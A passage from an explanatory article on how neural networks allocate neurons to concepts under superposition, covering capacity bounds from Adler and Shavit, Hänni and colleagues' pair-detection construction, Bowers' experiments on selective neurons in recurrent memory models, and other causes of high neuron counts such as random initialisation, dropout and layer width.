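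Raising errors to the fourth power instead of squaring them penalises large errors more heavily. Suppose a network can either make an error of 1 on 50 features and none on the other 50, or an error of 0.8 on all 100. The squared errors total 50 for the first option and 64 for the second, so ignoring half of the features is better. With fourth powers, the totals are 50 and about 41, so having all 100 features share the neurons is better. Changing the exponent can therefore change how many concepts get no neurons, even if the concepts, their frequencies and the size of the network stay the same.

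### Computing with shared neurons

Storing a concept takes fewer neurons than computing with it. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) compare the two. The number of neurons needed for storage can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of features, so a layer could in principle store exponentially many features. But for a broad class of computations, a network with $n$ neurons can compute at most about $n^2/\log n$ features.

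These formulas omit constant factors, so they describe how the limit grows but not its exact size. If we ignore the constants, 1,000 neurons could compute about 145,000 features. With an average of 20 neurons per feature, each neuron would help compute about 2,900 features.

One network constructed in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) takes $m$ features and detects every pair that is present together. It needs only about $m^{2/3}$ neurons, apart from logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors, 1,000 features would need roughly 100 neurons to cover all 499,500 pairs. The method relies on few features being present at a time, and its answers are approximate.

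This is fewer neurons than Adler and Shavit's limit seems to allow. The likely explanation is that their proof depends on how much information it takes to specify which features a network computes. Specifying every possible pair takes much less information than specifying a particular selection of pairs, because there is no selection to describe.

Errors from overlap can build up from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues therefore add layers that correct them, and show that a deep network with $d$ neurons per layer can emulate one with about $d^{1.5}$ neurons per layer. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) explains that Adler and Shavit reach a higher capacity by applying a threshold after each stage. It also cites a 2025 experiment in which Kong and colleagues reduced interference between features and improved a network's performance without adding parameters. This suggests that overlap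 lowers performance in trained networks too.

The number of weights also limits how many features a network can compute. Adler and Shavit show that computing $m$ features takes at least about $m \log m$ parameters, and conclude that one can remove only so many weights without losing features. A language model trained with most of its weights at zero should therefore be able to compute fewer features than a dense model with the same number of neurons. Each neuron would also combine fewer inputs, which might lower the number of concepts per neuron. The theory does not determine whether each concept would end up with more neurons or fewer.

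### Networks that hold several items at once

Experiments by Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues in 2014 and 2016 suggest that a task can favour neurons that each stand for one thing. They trained small recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry information forward, to model human short-term memory. Gale and colleagues, including Bowers, report that many neurons were perfectly selective for a particular letter or word, such as one for the letter "j".

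These neurons developed only when Bowers and colleagues trained the network to recall a series of words, not when they trained it on letters or words one at a time. They think this is because a network that holds several items at once has to avoid what they call the superposition catastrophe, in which overlapping patterns blend and become ambiguous.

Suppose four neurons represent four words in pairs:

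| Word | Neurons |
|---|---|
| cat | 1 and 2 |
| dog | 3 and 4 |
| sun | 1 and 3 |
| map | 2 and 4 |

Each pair of neurons identifies a single word. But "cat" and "dog" together switch on all four neurons, and so do "sun" and "map". With one neuron per word, the two combinations would switch on different neurons. Similarly, in the earlier calculation, the best number of neurons per concept fell when more concepts were active at once.

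The experiments support this explanation, but the tasks they compared also differ in other ways. Recalling a series requires a network to remember items over time and in order, not just to keep them apart. A network could also avoid ambiguous blends by using several neurons for "j", as long as none of them responded to other letters.

None of the hidden neurons in AlexNet, which classifies one photograph at a time, passed the same strict test. This fits the explanation, although a photograph can contain many objects.

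### Other reasons for a high count

A concept can also have many neurons for reasons that have little to do with its importance or with keeping concepts apart. Each of these causes has effects that an experimenter can check:

| Possible cause | What to expect if it is responsible |
|---|---|
| Random starting weights | Different training runs give the concept very different counts |
| Copies | The neurons fire for the same inputs, and removing some of them does little harm |
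| A broad concept | Each neuron fires for only part of the concept |
| Dropout | The count changes with the dropout rate |
| A wide layer | Widening the layer adds neurons for the concept, but few new concepts |

Calvo Tapia, Tyukin and Makarov (2020), in *Universal principles justify the existence of concept cells*, simulated neurons that learned 48 sound waves representing 12 musical notes. Each neuron began with random weights and gradually became selective for a sound that already activated it. Some notes ended up with more neurons than others, although no note was more important, since the learning rule had no task to optimise. Calvo Tapia and colleagues attribute the differences to the starting weights, and suggest that the groups would be more equal if the neurons suppressed each other.

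Chance alone can produce large differences in how many neurons each concept gets. If 300 neurons each came to represent one of 12 notes at random, the average would be 25 neurons per note, but the smallest group would typically have about 17 and the largest about 33. If one concept has twice as many neurons as another in one small network, the difference may therefore be due to chance.

Starting weights can also affect how many concepts a neuron represents. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Lecomte and colleagues, which found that starting weights can produce polysemantic neurons even in a network with enough capacity to give each feature its own neuron.

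Copies are useful if neurons are unreliable, as they are during training with dropout. If dropout switches off half the neurons at random, a concept with a single neuron is unavailable half the time. With seven copies, it is unavailable less than 1% of the time. Each further copy halves the time the concept is unavailable, so the benefit of adding one soon becomes small. If every neuron uses the same amount of resources, a concept that matters 1,000 times as much as another would justify only about ten more copies.

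However, dropout doesn't always lead real networks to make more detectors. The AlexNet that Zhou and colleagues trained with dropout made far fewer, possibly because it spread its information over many weakly selective neurons instead of copying the selective ones. Dropout may therefore cause a high count, but checking this requires comparing networks trained with and without it.

A broad concept can have many neurons because each covers a different part of it, as may be true of the 146 dog neurons in a ResNet50. One can test this by using pairs of neurons to detect dogs, either requiring both to fire or accepting either one. If the neurons respond to different breeds, requiring both will miss nearly all dogs, while accepting either will find more dogs than one neuron does. If they are copies, both rules will give about the same results as one neuron. If each neuron fires for all dogs but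 also for various other things, requiring both will remove many false alarms.

Zhang and colleagues saw signs of these patterns in sparse autoencoders. When few units were active per input, requiring more of them to fire together usually lowered F1. They attribute this to units that covered different parts of a concept. When many units were active, the same requirement usually raised F1, because each additional unit excluded more of the other inputs. Two autoencoders could therefore have the same number of selective units for a concept, even if the units cover different parts of it in one and jointly exclude other inputs in the other.

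The effect of widening a layer depends on whether the network still has concepts left to add. In the toy models, where features far outnumbered dimensions, doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features the network learned. According to the capacity account, a wider layer lowers the threshold $\lambda$, so some ignored concepts begin to share neurons and some that already shared neurons get a full dimension each. In AlexNet, widening the last convolutional layer beyond 768 neurons did not significantly increase the number of different concepts it detected.
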